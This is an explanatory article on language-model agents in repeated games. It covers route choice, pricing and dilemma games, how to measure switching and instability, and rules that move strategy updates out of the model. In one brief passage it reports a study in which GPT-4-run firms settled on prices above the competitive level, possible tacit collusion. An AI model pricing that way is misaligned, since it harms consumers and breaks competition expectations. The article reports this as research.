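# Separating reasoning from belief and strategy updating in language-model agents that play repeated games

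## The two jobs of an agent in a repeated game

A language-model agent is a program that describes a situation in text, sends the text to a large language model and acts on the reply. Researchers use such agents to play repeated games, in which the same players play many rounds and see the results of earlier ones. The agents may represent drivers choosing a road, firms setting a price or parties to a negotiation.

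In each round, the agent has to judge what just happened and decide how far that should change its beliefs or its play. An agent is unseparated if its language model does both jobs, judging the last round and writing the new strategy or belief. Many designs work this way, with the model doing both in a single reply. In a separated agent, the language model supplies only a judgement, such as that the south road is worth using more, and an explicit rule or module changes the strategy or belief.

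One reason to separate reasoning from updating is that agents that do both together often fail to settle on an action. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), four small open-weight models playing simple two-player games changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time when they could not exchange messages. Some games reward taking turns, so switching is not always a mistake. A builder therefore needs to know whether an agent switches because the game rewards it or because nothing in its design limits switching.

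### Two commuters and two roads

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes game theory as the tool for situations in which one agent's best action depends on what it expects others to do, and their best actions depend on what they expect it to do. For example, suppose Ines and Tom drive to the same town every morning, and each takes either a north road or a south road. Either road takes 20 minutes for a driver alone on it and 30 minutes if both use it.

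Ines cannot see Tom's plans, so she needs a belief, which is a probability distribution over something the agent cannot see, in this case Tom's choice of road. Let *p* be the probability she gives to Tom driving north. Her expected time is then 20 + 10*p* minutes on the north road and 30 − 10*p* on the south road. If *p* is 0.7, the north road takes an expected 27 minutes and the south road 23, so south is her best response, the action with the highest expected payoff given a belief about what the others will do. Her best response changes to north when *p* falls below one half.

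Ines need not commit to one road. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each available action, and the player uses those probabilities to draw a new action each round. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing alone. This game has three. Ines can take north and Tom south, they can do the reverse, or both can toss a fair coin every morning. If both toss a coin, either road takes 25 minutes on average, so neither driver has a reason to change. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed, a result that lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh (2026) call arguably the fundamental theorem of the subject. Traffic researchers apply the same idea to road networks, where a user equilibrium means that no traveller can do better by switching route.

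Once players reach an equilibrium, none has a reason to change strategy alone, but the definition does not explain how they get there, and sensible players can miss it. Suppose Ines and Tom both drive north on Monday and lose ten minutes. Each expects the other to drive north again, so both take the south road on Tuesday. By the same reasoning, both return to the north road on Wednesday. They calculate their best responses correctly, but each assumes the other will not change roads and switches completely after one morning. If each had shifted only a tenth of the probability from north to south, the expected times on the two roads would have been closer, leaving less reason to shift further.

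Language-model agents behave very similarly. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, had 18 agents built on GPT-4o choose between two routes for 40 rounds. Each driver on a route with *n* drivers lost 10*n* + 210 points, so at equilibrium nine drivers take each route and lose 300 points each. A driver who switched routes alone would lose 310. In a game shown in one of the study's sample prompts, 13 agents took the lower route in the first round, 17 took the upper route in the second, and 14 took the lower route in the third. In the second round, the 17 agents on the upper route lost 380 points each, while the one on the lower route lost 220.

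### The prompt is the only memory

Ines remembers Monday, but a language model keeps nothing between calls. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each text-generation request as independent and stateless, and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversational history every time. Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their own servers (Anthropic's version is in beta), so developers have less to resend. The model still works from text, and OpenAI bills the earlier text as input to each new request.

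Sun and Li (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, formally define the model as a rule that turns a dialogue history *h* into a probability distribution over replies, from which the program draws one. After each simulated day, the program adds the new travel times and the model's reply to *h* and sends the longer history to the model the next day. The same history can produce different replies because each is drawn at random, and every reply becomes part of the evidence for all later ones.

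So one odd answer can affect later rounds. Suppose the model playing Ines happens to write on Thursday that the north road is unreliable. On Friday, the prompt includes that sentence as her own earlier judgement, alongside the real travel times. Experiments outside games suggest that such sentences influence later answers. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) had models keep a running sum over many turns, then altered the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. The larger that share, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models were no less susceptible, but "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, were largely unaffected.

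That escape does not always work. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) reports losses of 38% on mathematics and 40% on coding when the conversation contained wrong answers, for a group of models that included Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), some models still did badly at an arithmetic puzzle after correctly labelling the earlier draft wrong, while others partly recovered. These tasks all have right answers, and a repeated game usually has no answer key, so the results are only suggestive here.

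In a game, one agent's odd remark can also affect another agent's prompts. Ines's remark changes her road, which changes Tom's travel time, which goes into Tom's next prompt. The effect grows when one agent represents many people, as in Sun and Li's simulations, where a single agent sets the route shares of a whole class of travellers. Sun and Li found that outcomes varied more from run to run when each day's judgement came from one reply instead of a majority vote over ten. They attribute this to odd single-day judgements that later updates and the dialogue history amplify. Their agents already separated reasoning from updating, so a fixed update rule does not by itself remove odd judgements from the history.

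The developer controls the text the model reads before each round. Goodyear and colleagues compared full transcripts, which include the model's own past replies, with plain summaries of choices and results. Anthropic's guide notes that earlier turns in the model's voice need not have been written by the model. This control matters for separating reasoning from updating because a program that computes a new strategy outside the model has to write the result into the text before the next round.

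### One round, link by link

A round is easier to follow as a chain. The table shows Ines's figures for a morning when she and Tom have both driven north.

| Link | What happens | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | The prompt reports 30 minutes on the north road; the south road would have taken 20 | The program |
| Judge | South deserves more use | The model |
| Update the belief | The probability that Tom drives north rises from 0.70 to 0.73 | The model or a module |
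| Update the strategy | The probability of driving south rises from 0.5 to 0.6 | The model or a rule |
| Act | Ines's road for tomorrow comes out of a random draw | The model or the program |

Few agents make every step between observing and acting explicit. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) gives a typical prompt for a repeated game, which lists the payoffs and all past rounds and asks for a single letter, the next action. That letter shows none of the steps that led to it. Sun and Li's agents keep an explicit mixed strategy but no explicit belief about other travellers.

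A builder can split the work at the strategy update, as Sun and Li do. The model still reads the travel report and names the options it would use more often, but a rule turns those names into new probabilities. The model makes the judgments that are hard to write as a formula, such as whether saving ten minutes of driving is worth a toll to someone on a given salary, and the builder sets how much the strategy can change in one day.

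A separate module can also handle the belief update. Suppose it counts Tom's choices, and he has taken the north road on seven of the first ten mornings. The module puts the probability that he will take it next time at 0.70. If he does, the estimate rises to eight out of eleven, or 0.73. After a year of play, a single morning will hardly change it. The model receives the estimate and still has to choose an action. When the evidence is verbal, such as Tom mentioning roadworks, the model may also have to interpret it before any module can count it.

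Alternatively, the builder can have the model state its belief and use ordinary code to work out the best response, comparing 27 minutes with 23. Sobotka and colleagues give a reason to do this. They trained linear probes, which are simple statistical models, on the language models' internal activity to decode what it contained about the hidden parts of the game. They calculated that acting optimally on these decoded beliefs would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. Most builders, however, can get only the beliefs a model states in words, and these were mostly less accurate than the decoded ones.

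These separations have different effects. Code that computes a best response removes arithmetic errors, but the best response itself can change abruptly. Ines's switches from north to south as her belief goes from 0.49 to 0.51. If her belief swings, her choice of road will swing too, even when the arithmetic is correct. Any limit on movement has to come from the strategy update or the belief update, so a builder who wants stable play should look there first. A rule could also do the judging. In a simple traffic game, "favour yesterday's fastest route" is enough, though the language model then has nothing left to do.

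Language models are bad at choosing actions at random with the right probabilities. Sun and Li cite two studies in which models playing rock-paper-scissors chose the three moves unevenly, although the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. A program that stores the probabilities can sample from them correctly.

### Thinking step by step leaves the update with the model

Separation differs from the much more common technique of asking the model to "think step by step" so that it writes out its reasoning before it answers. With that technique, the model still writes the answer, and the request doesn't limit how much the answer can differ from the previous one.

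Sun and Li's prompts show the difference, because all three of their designs include the instruction to think step by step. In the simplest design, they ask the model for a new strategy. In another, they first ask which routes deserve more use and then ask for the new strategy. In the separated design, they ask the same question about routes but pass the model's reply to a rule. The last two designs therefore differ in whether the model or the rule produces the new probabilities, and hardly at all in how much reasoning the model does.

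Goodyear and colleagues ended every prompt with the same request, but agents with full transcripts still swung between the routes. In the chat logs, the researchers saw agents reasoning only from the previous round. These agents made the same mistake as Ines and Tom but reasoned at greater length, and longer reasoning about one morning's traffic can still lead to a complete change of road.

None of this proves that updating has to happen outside the model. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) keeps both belief and best response inside it, and argues that agents which infer their opponents' strategies and plan ahead will, under stated assumptions, eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. But that result is for infinitely repeated games, and a simulation may run for 40 or 50 rounds. Keeping the update inside the model also makes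 it harder to inspect. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) had to reverse-engineer update equations from its agents' written reasoning and fit them to the recorded play to find out what rule they were following. With a separated agent, researchers can read the update rule in the code, though the model's judgement may still need study.

### Who needs play to settle

Planners who simulate a population have the clearest need for a simulation that settles. To predict the effect of a toll, a city runs the simulation with and without it and compares the traffic. If traffic is still fluctuating when the runs end, the comparison depends on which day the planner stopped. Sun and Li give this failure to settle as one reason that simulations run entirely by language models are unreliable for evaluating policy.

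In pricing experiments, the finding is the level at which prices settle. Sun and Li cite an experiment by Han, Wu and Xiao (2023) in which firms run by GPT-4 competed on price without communicating, and prices converged above the competitive level but below the monopoly one. A regulator would want to be sure that prices stay there before calling it tacit collusion. Stability is also not good in itself, since a cartel is stable too.

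Sobotka and colleagues found that over extended negotiations, the models' belief updates drifted away from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence. They warn that short trials can miss failures that appear late.

The direct evidence that separation makes play settle comes mainly from Sun and Li's traffic simulations, which they describe as a stylised proof of concept, with no calibration to real travellers. They compared separated with unseparated agents using only one language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, on a handful of small or standard test networks, and they do not prove that the separated agents must converge.

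## Measuring instability before changing the agent

When agents keep changing course, it is better to measure the instability before adding an update rule. People call at least four different things "instability", and a rule that limits how far a strategy moves will not fix all of them. An agent can change its action from one round to the next, the probabilities behind its actions can drift, play can stay far from equilibrium, and the same simulation can end differently each time it runs.

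Any of these can occur without the others. If Ines and Tom each choose a road by tossing a fair coin every morning, they are at an equilibrium and their strategies never change, but each of them still switches roads on about half the mornings.

| Kind of instability | Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Switching between rounds | Share of adjacent rounds in which the agent changes its action | Whether the change was sensible |
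| Drift of the probabilities | Squared change in an action's probability from one round to the next | Random changes of action under a steady strategy |
| Distance from equilibrium | Relative gap | Travellers who trade places while the totals stay the same |
| Run-to-run variation | Standard deviation of the final outcome over repeated runs | Swings within a run, if every run ends in the same place |

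### The switching rate

The switching rate *S* is the share of pairs of adjacent rounds in which an agent changes its action. Ten rounds contain nine such pairs. An agent that plays ABABABABAB changes nine times, so *S* is 1. An agent that plays AAAAABBBBB changes once, so *S* is 1/9. Both agents play A five times and B five times, so counting their actions would not distinguish them.

Some switching is pure chance. Suppose an agent has no memory and draws A with probability *p* in every round. Two adjacent rounds differ if it draws A and then B, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), or B and then A, which has probability (1 − *p*)*p*. The expected switching rate is the sum:

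*S* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

The expected switch rate, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is highest when *p* is one half, where it equals one half. If an agent switches more than half the time over a long record, independent draws from a fixed strategy cannot explain it, so its choices must follow some pattern over time.

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari's *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* gives a more general formula for agents whose habits stay the same throughout: *S* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between consecutive actions. Perfect alternation has *p* = 1/2 and ρ = −1, so *S* = 1.

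The test needs a long record. A fair coin produces five or more changes out of nine in half of all ten-round games, so a switching rate above one half in a single short game doesn't show that the choices are non-random. Eight or nine changes are much rarer, occurring in about 2% of games. A rate near one half also doesn't show that the choices are random. AABBAABBAA is perfectly regular, but its switching rate is 4/9, which a coin could easily produce.

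### Drift and uncertainty

The switching rate mixes two causes that call for different repairs. Let *p* be the probability of A in one round and *q* its probability in the next. If the agent draws its actions independently, the chance that they differ splits exactly into two parts:

*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = (*q* − *p*)² + [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)]

The squared term is drift, the change in the strategy itself. The terms in square brackets are action uncertainty, which remains even when the strategy does not change.

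If Ines chooses her road by tossing a fair coin on both mornings, drift is 0 and uncertainty is 0.50, so the chance that she changes roads is 0.50. If her probability of taking a given road moves from 0.5 to 0.6, drift is 0.01 and uncertainty is 0.49, so the chance that she changes roads is still 0.50. If that probability moves from 0.9 to 0.1, drift is 0.64 and uncertainty is 0.18, so the chance rises to 0.82.

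Limiting the step size reduces drift but does little about the uncertainty of a strategy near one half. An agent with a good update rule may therefore still switch in half of all rounds, and a builder who looked only at *S* would conclude that the rule had failed. This problem does not arise in Sun and Li's simulations, where the mixed strategy sets the route shares directly. No actions are drawn, so the daily traffic shows only the drift.

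Measuring the two parts requires the probability of each action. A program that stores a mixed strategy already has these probabilities. For open-weight models, Lorè and colleagues read off the probability that the model assigned to each of the two possible answers. With a closed model, or one that reasons at length before it answers, the practical method is to send the same prompt many times and count how often each answer appears.

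A follow-up experiment shows why it matters to measure switching separately from uncertainty. Removing one component of the internal activity of Qwen, a small open-weight model, while it played raised its switching rate from 6% to 70%. The average uncertainty of its choices, measured as entropy, was only 0.125 out of a maximum of 0.693, roughly what a 97-to-3 preference gives. The model was switching between near-certain choices from one round to the next, rather than becoming indecisive.

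### Distance from equilibrium

In traffic, the usual measure of distance from user equilibrium is the relative gap. It is the total time travellers would save if they all took the fastest route, with the day's travel times held fixed, divided by the total time they actually spent. Suppose 60% of travellers take a route that takes 31 minutes and 40% take one that takes 29. The average traveller spends 0.6 × 31 + 0.4 × 29 = 30.2 minutes. If everyone spent 29 minutes, the average saving would be 1.2 minutes, so the relative gap is 1.2/30.2, or about 0.04.

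Travellers couldn't all save that much time, since the 29-minute route would slow down if everyone moved to it. The gap measures how much reason travellers have to switch routes, and it is zero exactly when they have none. The GPT-4o drivers described earlier, who crowded onto one route and then the other, had gaps of about 0.18, 0.41 and 0.24 in their first three rounds.

Averaging across rounds before measuring instability can hide it. In one version of that experiment, Goodyear and colleagues found that an average of 9.03 drivers took the upper route and 8.97 the lower. These averages are close to the equilibrium of nine each and to the 9.02 and 8.98 that people averaged in an earlier laboratory study. But the reported spread around the agents' averages was 7.26 drivers. The averages were near nine because crowding on the upper route in some rounds cancelled out crowding on the lower route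 in others. Goodyear and colleagues therefore also counted the drivers on the emptier route in each round. When agents read full transcripts, only about 15% of drivers took that route, compared with 50% in an even split.

The same thing had already happened in one of the first route-choice experiments with language models. In *AI-Driven Day-to-Day Route Choice*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024) had 16 agents choose between two identical routes for 100 days. Each route took 6 minutes plus 2 for every traveller on it, so at equilibrium eight travellers take each route and spend 22 minutes. With the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, the first route took 22.3 minutes on average, the closest to equilibrium of the five models tested. But that route's travel time had a standard deviation of 13.2 minutes, the largest of the five, compared with 3.6 for people in a laboratory.

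If sixteen travellers each chose a route by tossing a coin, the standard deviation would be 4 minutes, close to the human result. If all sixteen took the same route and switched together every day, it would be 16 minutes. GPT-4o's result was much closer to the second figure. One agent's prompt records a day when the first route took 6 minutes and the second took 38, the times that result when every traveller takes the second route.

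The agents did this even though the program gave each of them a smoothed average of past travel times, in which the newest observation counted for only 20%. Wang and colleagues found much more stable play on a larger network with five routes for each trip. By day 100, with all but one of the models, fewer than a fifth of travellers changed route from one day to the next, and with GPT-4o almost none did. The prompt and the sampling settings also differed, so the comparison cannot show why play was more stable, but it does show that a model does not have a single switching rate across all games.

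People also keep changing their choices after the totals have settled. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes experiments in which human players decide whether to enter a market with limited room. The number of entrants settles near the efficient level, but individual choices remain hard to predict. In traffic, for example, this unpredictability would be a problem for someone who wants to know what each driver does, but not for a planner who needs only traffic volumes.

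An agent's moves can also follow a predictable pattern even when their frequencies match the equilibrium. In a guessing game where the equilibrium is to play A half the time, an agent that strictly alternates matches that frequency exactly, but an opponent who notices the pattern can beat it in every round. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about its own measure of distance from equilibrium.

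### Variation from run to run

One run is not enough to predict how the next will end. Sun and Li ran each of their richer traffic scenarios, with tolls or crowded buses, ten times. They plotted all ten runs and, as a summary, averaged the six closest to the mean path. This average gives a cleaner curve but leaves out the unusual runs, which someone assessing stability would want to see.

Results can vary widely between runs even without any switching within a run. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play 16 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each player earned 64 points if both always cooperated and 32 if both always defected. They ran most pairings five times. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 reached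 64 with almost no variation. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 averaged between 31.4 and 49.4, and the 49.4 average had a spread of 15.5 points either way.

If half the runs had locked into cooperation and half into defection, the average would have been 48 and the standard deviation 16. The totals alone do not show that this happened, but agents could produce figures like these without ever changing their action within a game. In that case there would be no oscillation to damp, and a builder would need to look at how the runs begin.

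### Four small models that alternate

Lorè and colleagues measured switching in four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model played four games against a copy of itself, under six framings such as a business deal or an international negotiation. For every combination, 100 pairs each played ten rounds without knowing how many there would be. In the condition without messages, the agents saw only the payoffs and the history of play. All four games used the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, in different arrangements. The table gives the share of adjacent rounds in which agents switched.

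| Game | What pays in a single round | Qwen 2.5 7B | Granite 3.3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Falcon 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | B, whatever the partner does | 85.2% | 95.2% | 44.0% | 52.3% |
| Snowdrift | The opposite of the partner's action | 99.5% | 98.5% | 53.8% | 42.5% |
| Stag Hunt | The same as the partner's action | 93.3% | 80.5% | 16.7% | 25.1% |
| Harmony | A, whatever the partner does | 99.8% | 92.7% | 13.4% | 27.9% |
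| Average | | 94.4% | 91.7% | 32.0% | 37.0% |

Two of the four models switch nearly every round and the other two switch about a third of the time, so the overall mean of 63.8% is not close to any model's rate.

The instability is clearest in Harmony, because an agent there never has a reason to leave A. Qwen switched to or from A in almost every round and earned 2.4 points per round, whereas two agents that always played A would have earned 5 each. Across all four games, 91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents switched actions at all nine opportunities.

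Tit-for-tat, in which each agent copies its partner's last action, cannot explain the behaviour of most of the alternating pairs in Harmony. Two tit-for-tat players who open with the same action repeat it forever, so *S* is 0. If they open with different actions, they swap every round, so one is always on A while the other is on B. In Harmony, both agents switched every time in 591 of 600 Qwen pairs, and 73.4% of those pairs moved in step, going from both playing A to both playing B and back. For Granite, the figures were 498 pairs and 59.0%.

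In Snowdrift, moving in step could be the same mistake that Ines and Tom made when they both changed roads. But this cannot explain the pattern in Harmony, where the best response never changes. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may tend not to repeat their last answer, which fits the pattern in all four games. They did not test this, which would require varying how the prompt presents the earlier rounds.

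A steady population average can hide all of this. If 100 agents switch actions every round and half of them start on A, exactly 50 play A in each round, so the average never changes. In Harmony, Qwen's overall share of A was 50.1%, which by itself would suggest that it was choosing at random.

Gemma's play looks quite different from Qwen's. Gemma chose A in 93% of its Harmony rounds and switched actions 13.4% of the time, close to the rate of about 13% expected if it had drawn A independently each round with that probability. The comparison is rough because it pools the six framings, but it suggests a settled preference with occasional random lapses and little sign of a cycle. Both models leave an action they should have kept, but a builder would treat them differently.

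Letting each agent send its partner one sentence before every round cut the average switching rate to 18.9%. The study left out models trained to reason at length, so its figures may not hold for stronger systems.

### Little evidence on frontier reasoning models

No study from 2026 appears to report a switching rate for frontier reasoning models. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) comes closest, reporting that reasoning models cooperated in every round of Harmony under every condition. Their switching rate in that game was therefore zero, so they did not show the failure that was nearly universal in Qwen. Older models without reasoning, such as Claude 3.5, often failed to cooperate in the same game. When the researchers set reasoning effort to its minimum, they saw one failure to cooperate, by Claude 4.6, after its partner had refused to cooperate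 four times in a row.

Harmony is the easiest of the four games, though, since one action is always best. Games in which agents must avoid crowding each other are harder, and there is less evidence about them. *When Agents Lie* (2026) includes a version of the El Farol problem, in which a bar is worth visiting only if not too many others go. The average payoff of GPT agents in this game fluctuated between −2.70 and 0.65 over ten rounds without settling. Average payoffs do not show how many agents changed their minds, so they cannot be used to calculate a switching rate.

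More reasoning doesn't reliably make play more consistent either. In experiments by Georgousis and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was equally consistent with extended thinking on or off, and DeepSeek R1, which always reasons at length, was among the models that did worse against copies of themselves.

### When steady play is bad and equilibrium is the wrong target

A low switching rate can itself be a failure. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-4 in Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to choose the same option but disagree about which is better. If they match, one earns 10 points and the other 7; otherwise, both earn nothing. People often solve this by taking turns.

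GPT-4 played ten rounds with a scripted partner that alternated between the two players' favourite options. It chose its own favourite every time, so its switching rate was zero. It matched its partner in half the rounds and scored 50 points, whereas alternating would have scored 85. When the researchers asked it to predict the partner's next move, it was right from round 5 onwards, so it had recognised the pattern. It began to alternate only when they had it make that prediction before choosing, which raised its switching rate and improved its play.

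Distance from equilibrium can mislead in the same way, because players in a repeated game may do better by staying away from the single-round equilibrium. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang had agents built on Gemini Pro choose how much to produce in a shared market. In a game with two identical agents, each earned its own quantity multiplied by the difference between 15 and the combined quantity. Each agent earns 25 at the Nash equilibrium, where both produce 5 units, but about 28 if both produce 3.75.

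Both agents opened with an output of 5. One cut its output to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were at 3.75. An assessor tracking distance from Nash equilibrium would have seen it grow from zero while the agents earned more and their play stabilized.

The prompt strongly influenced these results. Agents told to maximise profit in the current round alone did converge to the Nash equilibrium. When the prompt didn't mention how long the game would last, agents seemed to switch at random between short-term and long-term play. In a second game, where agents bid for a shared resource, those prompted to cooperate were told outright that everyone gains if all bids fall, so they were partly just following instructions. The paper also presents a few example games rather than averages over many. Still, one counterexample is enough to show that steady play and Nash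 play are different goals.

Game theory gives another reason for this caution. If both players know when a Prisoner's Dilemma will end, the standard prediction is that they defect in every round. Cooperating in the last round cannot earn any later cooperation, so both defect there, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. If they do not know when it will end, cooperating for as long as the partner does can be an equilibrium strategy. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) had models play 15 rounds without telling them the length. They cooperated about 90% of the time, and because they did not know the length, the paper does not count this as a departure from equilibrium.

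User equilibrium is still a sensible benchmark for traffic with many anonymous drivers. No driver can reward or punish thousands of others by changing route, so drivers gain nothing from the patience that helped two producers. With two firms or two negotiators, the builder has to decide what the agents should achieve before treating any distance from equilibrium as an error.

### Separating a sound response from noise

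An agent should sometimes change its actions because the other player has changed theirs. Yao and colleagues tested how an agent responds to such a change by forcing one producer to raise its output from 3.75 to 5.625. The other agent raised its own output to 5 in response. When they then cut the first producer's output to 2.5, the other agent went back to 3.75. A switching rate would count two changes, but both were reasonable because the agent punished a breach and then forgave it.

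A scripted partner makes such cases easier to judge, because the builder knows what the agent was responding to. Georgousis and colleagues matched their models with an opponent that always defects. The best response is to always defect too, which earns 32 points over 16 rounds. Most models learned to defect within about four rounds and scored around 30. Mistral Large, under one of the prompts, averaged 18.6 with a spread of 10.6. Because its opponent always defected, the instability must have come from the agent.

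The same agent can then play against copies of itself. If it is stable against the scripted opponent but oscillates against its copies, each agent is probably overreacting to the others' last moves. Limiting how far one round can shift the strategy addresses this. If the agent also oscillates against an opponent that never changes, perhaps because it avoids repeating its last answer, slower learning may not help. The builder should then check how the model turns a strategy into an action, and consider having a program sample the action instead.

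## Moving the strategy update into a fixed rule

A program can limit how much a strategy changes only if it stores the strategy as numbers. Sun and Li therefore give each agent a probability for every route. Each day the language model picks which routes to use more often, and code computes the new probabilities. They publish their prompts and both update rules, so others can reproduce the design closely.

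### One agent for each group of travellers

Earlier traffic simulations ran a separate language-model agent for every traveller. Sun and Li instead use a representative agent, an idea from macroeconomics in which one hypothetical decision-maker stands in for a group of identical people. Travellers belong to the same group if they share an origin, a destination and a type, such as an income level. If a group has 1,000 travellers and its agent's mixed strategy over three routes is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the program assigns 500, 300 and 200 travellers to those routes. The law of large numbers justifies this, because the shares would be very close to these if each traveller drew a route independently.

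The largest test network has 528 origin-destination pairs, so it needs 528 agents, however many people travel between them. However, everyone in a group has to learn in the same way, so two commuters with the same salary and the same trip cannot differ in how quickly they give up on a bad road.

Before the first day, the model receives standing instructions in three parts: a description of the traveller and the options, a request for a mixed strategy, and the daily task with its answer format. In the second part, Sun and Li tell the agent to explore the options and "eventually settle on one or more preferred choices". All three of their designs include this instruction, so it cannot explain why one design is steadier than another, but a builder who copies the prompt should know that they are also telling the agent to settle. After receiving the instructions, the model proposes a starting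 strategy, unless the builder supplies one.

In the separated design, each day runs as follows:

1. The program multiplies each agent's probabilities by the size of its group to get the traffic on every route.
2. It computes the travel times that this traffic produces.
3. It writes the results for all the agent's options into a message.
4. It asks the model which options it would like to use more often, and reads the reinforced set from the reply.
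5. A rule turns the old probabilities and the reinforced set into new probabilities.
6. The program adds the day's messages and the new strategy to the dialogue history.

In the simplest experiments, the message in step 3 is a list of travel times. More detailed experiments use the model's ability to read. For a minibus that sometimes fills up, the program expresses the probability of being left behind as a share of the week's working days. For a commute by bus and metro, it describes each leg of the trip, including how crowded it was.

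### Three ways to get tomorrow's strategy

Sun and Li compare this procedure with two others that leave the new probabilities to the model.

| | Model writes the strategy | Model names the set, then writes the strategy | Model names the set, a rule does the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per agent per day | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| First question | How do you revise your strategy? | Which options should gain probability? | Which options should gain probability? |
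| Second question | None | How will you update your strategy to reinforce them? | The program adds this question and an answer to the history without calling the model |
| Source of the new probabilities | The model's reply | The model's second reply | A formula |
| Limit on one day's change | None | None | The step size |

In the middle design, the second reply does not have to follow from the first. The model could name one route and then raise the probability of another, or move nearly everyone to the route it named. The separated design prevents both and needs half as many calls.

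### The law of effect and the two rules

The psychologist Edward Thorndike called the tendency of people and animals to repeat actions that had satisfying results the "law of effect". In 1955, Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller used this principle to build a mathematical model of how animals and people learned in experiments. In their model, each outcome is either a success or a failure, and an action becomes more probable after a success. In 1973, John Cross extended the idea so that the probability rises more after a larger reward. Behavioural economists call such models reinforcement learning, and Sun and Li use the term in that sense. They never retrain their language model, but use it to decide which outcomes count as successes.

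Let *η* be the step size and *s* the total probability that the reinforced set has today. Rule 1, which resembles Bush and Mosteller's model, first computes the set's new total:

*s*′ = (1 − *η*)*s* + *η*

It then multiplies the probability of every option in the set by *s*′/*s*, and that of every other option by 1 − *η*.

Suppose the strategy is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the model reinforces only the second option, and the step size is 0.25. For that option, *s* is 0.3 and *s*′ is 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.475. The first option falls to 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 and the third to 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. The new strategy is (0.375, 0.475, 0.15), which adds up to 1.

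Rule 2 comes from the multiplicative weights method, a standard algorithm in computer science. It multiplies the probability of each reinforced option by e^*η*, leaves the others unchanged, and divides all of them by their new sum. With the same numbers, e^0.25 is about 1.284, so the second option's weight rises from 0.3 to 0.385. The weights now sum to 1.085, and dividing by that gives (0.461, 0.355, 0.184).

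| | Option 1 | Option 2 (reinforced) | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Tomorrow, Rule 1 | 0.375 | 0.475 | 0.150 |
| Tomorrow, Rule 2 | 0.461 | 0.355 | 0.184 |

The same step size moves the second option by 17.5 percentage points under Rule 1 and by 5.5 under Rule 2. Both rules keep the proportions within the reinforced set and within the remaining options, so they differ only in how much total probability the reinforced set gains. If *s* is the set's total probability before the update, Rule 1 adds *η*(1 − *s*) to it, while Rule 2 multiplies its odds, *s*/(1 − *s*), by e^*η*.

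The difference is largest for options the agent has almost abandoned. If a route has a probability of 0.01 and the model reinforces it alone with a step size of 0.25, Rule 1 raises it to about 0.26 in a single day, while Rule 2 raises it to 0.013. Rule 1 suits a setting where a closed road may reopen and travellers should return quickly. Rule 2 gives better protection against one strange reply, which can move the set's total probability by at most about 6 percentage points at that step size. Because the rules respond so differently, a step size tuned for one should not be reused in the other.

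Neither rule can raise an option's probability from exactly zero. Rule 2 multiplies the probability by a number, so zero stays zero. Rule 1 divides by *s*, which fails if every reinforced option has probability zero. Because the model may write the starting strategy itself, the program should check that every option starts with a probability above zero.

In the earlier example of two commuters, Rule 1 with a step size of 0.2 raises Ines's probability of driving south from 0.5 to 0.6. The result is 0.6 however strongly the model's reasoning supports the south road that morning. Sun and Li also shrink the step size as the days pass, so that later judgements change the strategy less.

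### When the model reinforces nothing

If the model answers that no option deserves more use, the program skips the rule and keeps the strategy as it is. It adds the day's results, the question and the model's reply to the history, but does not add a statement of a new strategy.

Allowing the model to answer with the empty set matters because both rules change the strategy whenever the model reinforces some but not all of the options in use, even at equilibrium. An agent that could not answer "none" would have to keep changing a good strategy, and only a shrinking step size could make those changes smaller. Reinforcing every option would also leave the probabilities unchanged under either rule, but Sun and Li's instructions forbid that answer.

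If the program cannot read a reply, it is safer to ask again and count such failures separately than to treat the reply as an empty set. Treating it as empty would keep the simulation running, but it would also make a malfunctioning agent look satisfied.

### What the model may answer

Every option the model puts in the reinforced set gets the same reinforcement, even if one route saved half an hour and another saved two minutes. Sun and Li list this among the limitations of their method and suggest graded signals, in which the model would also output a strength of preference for each option.

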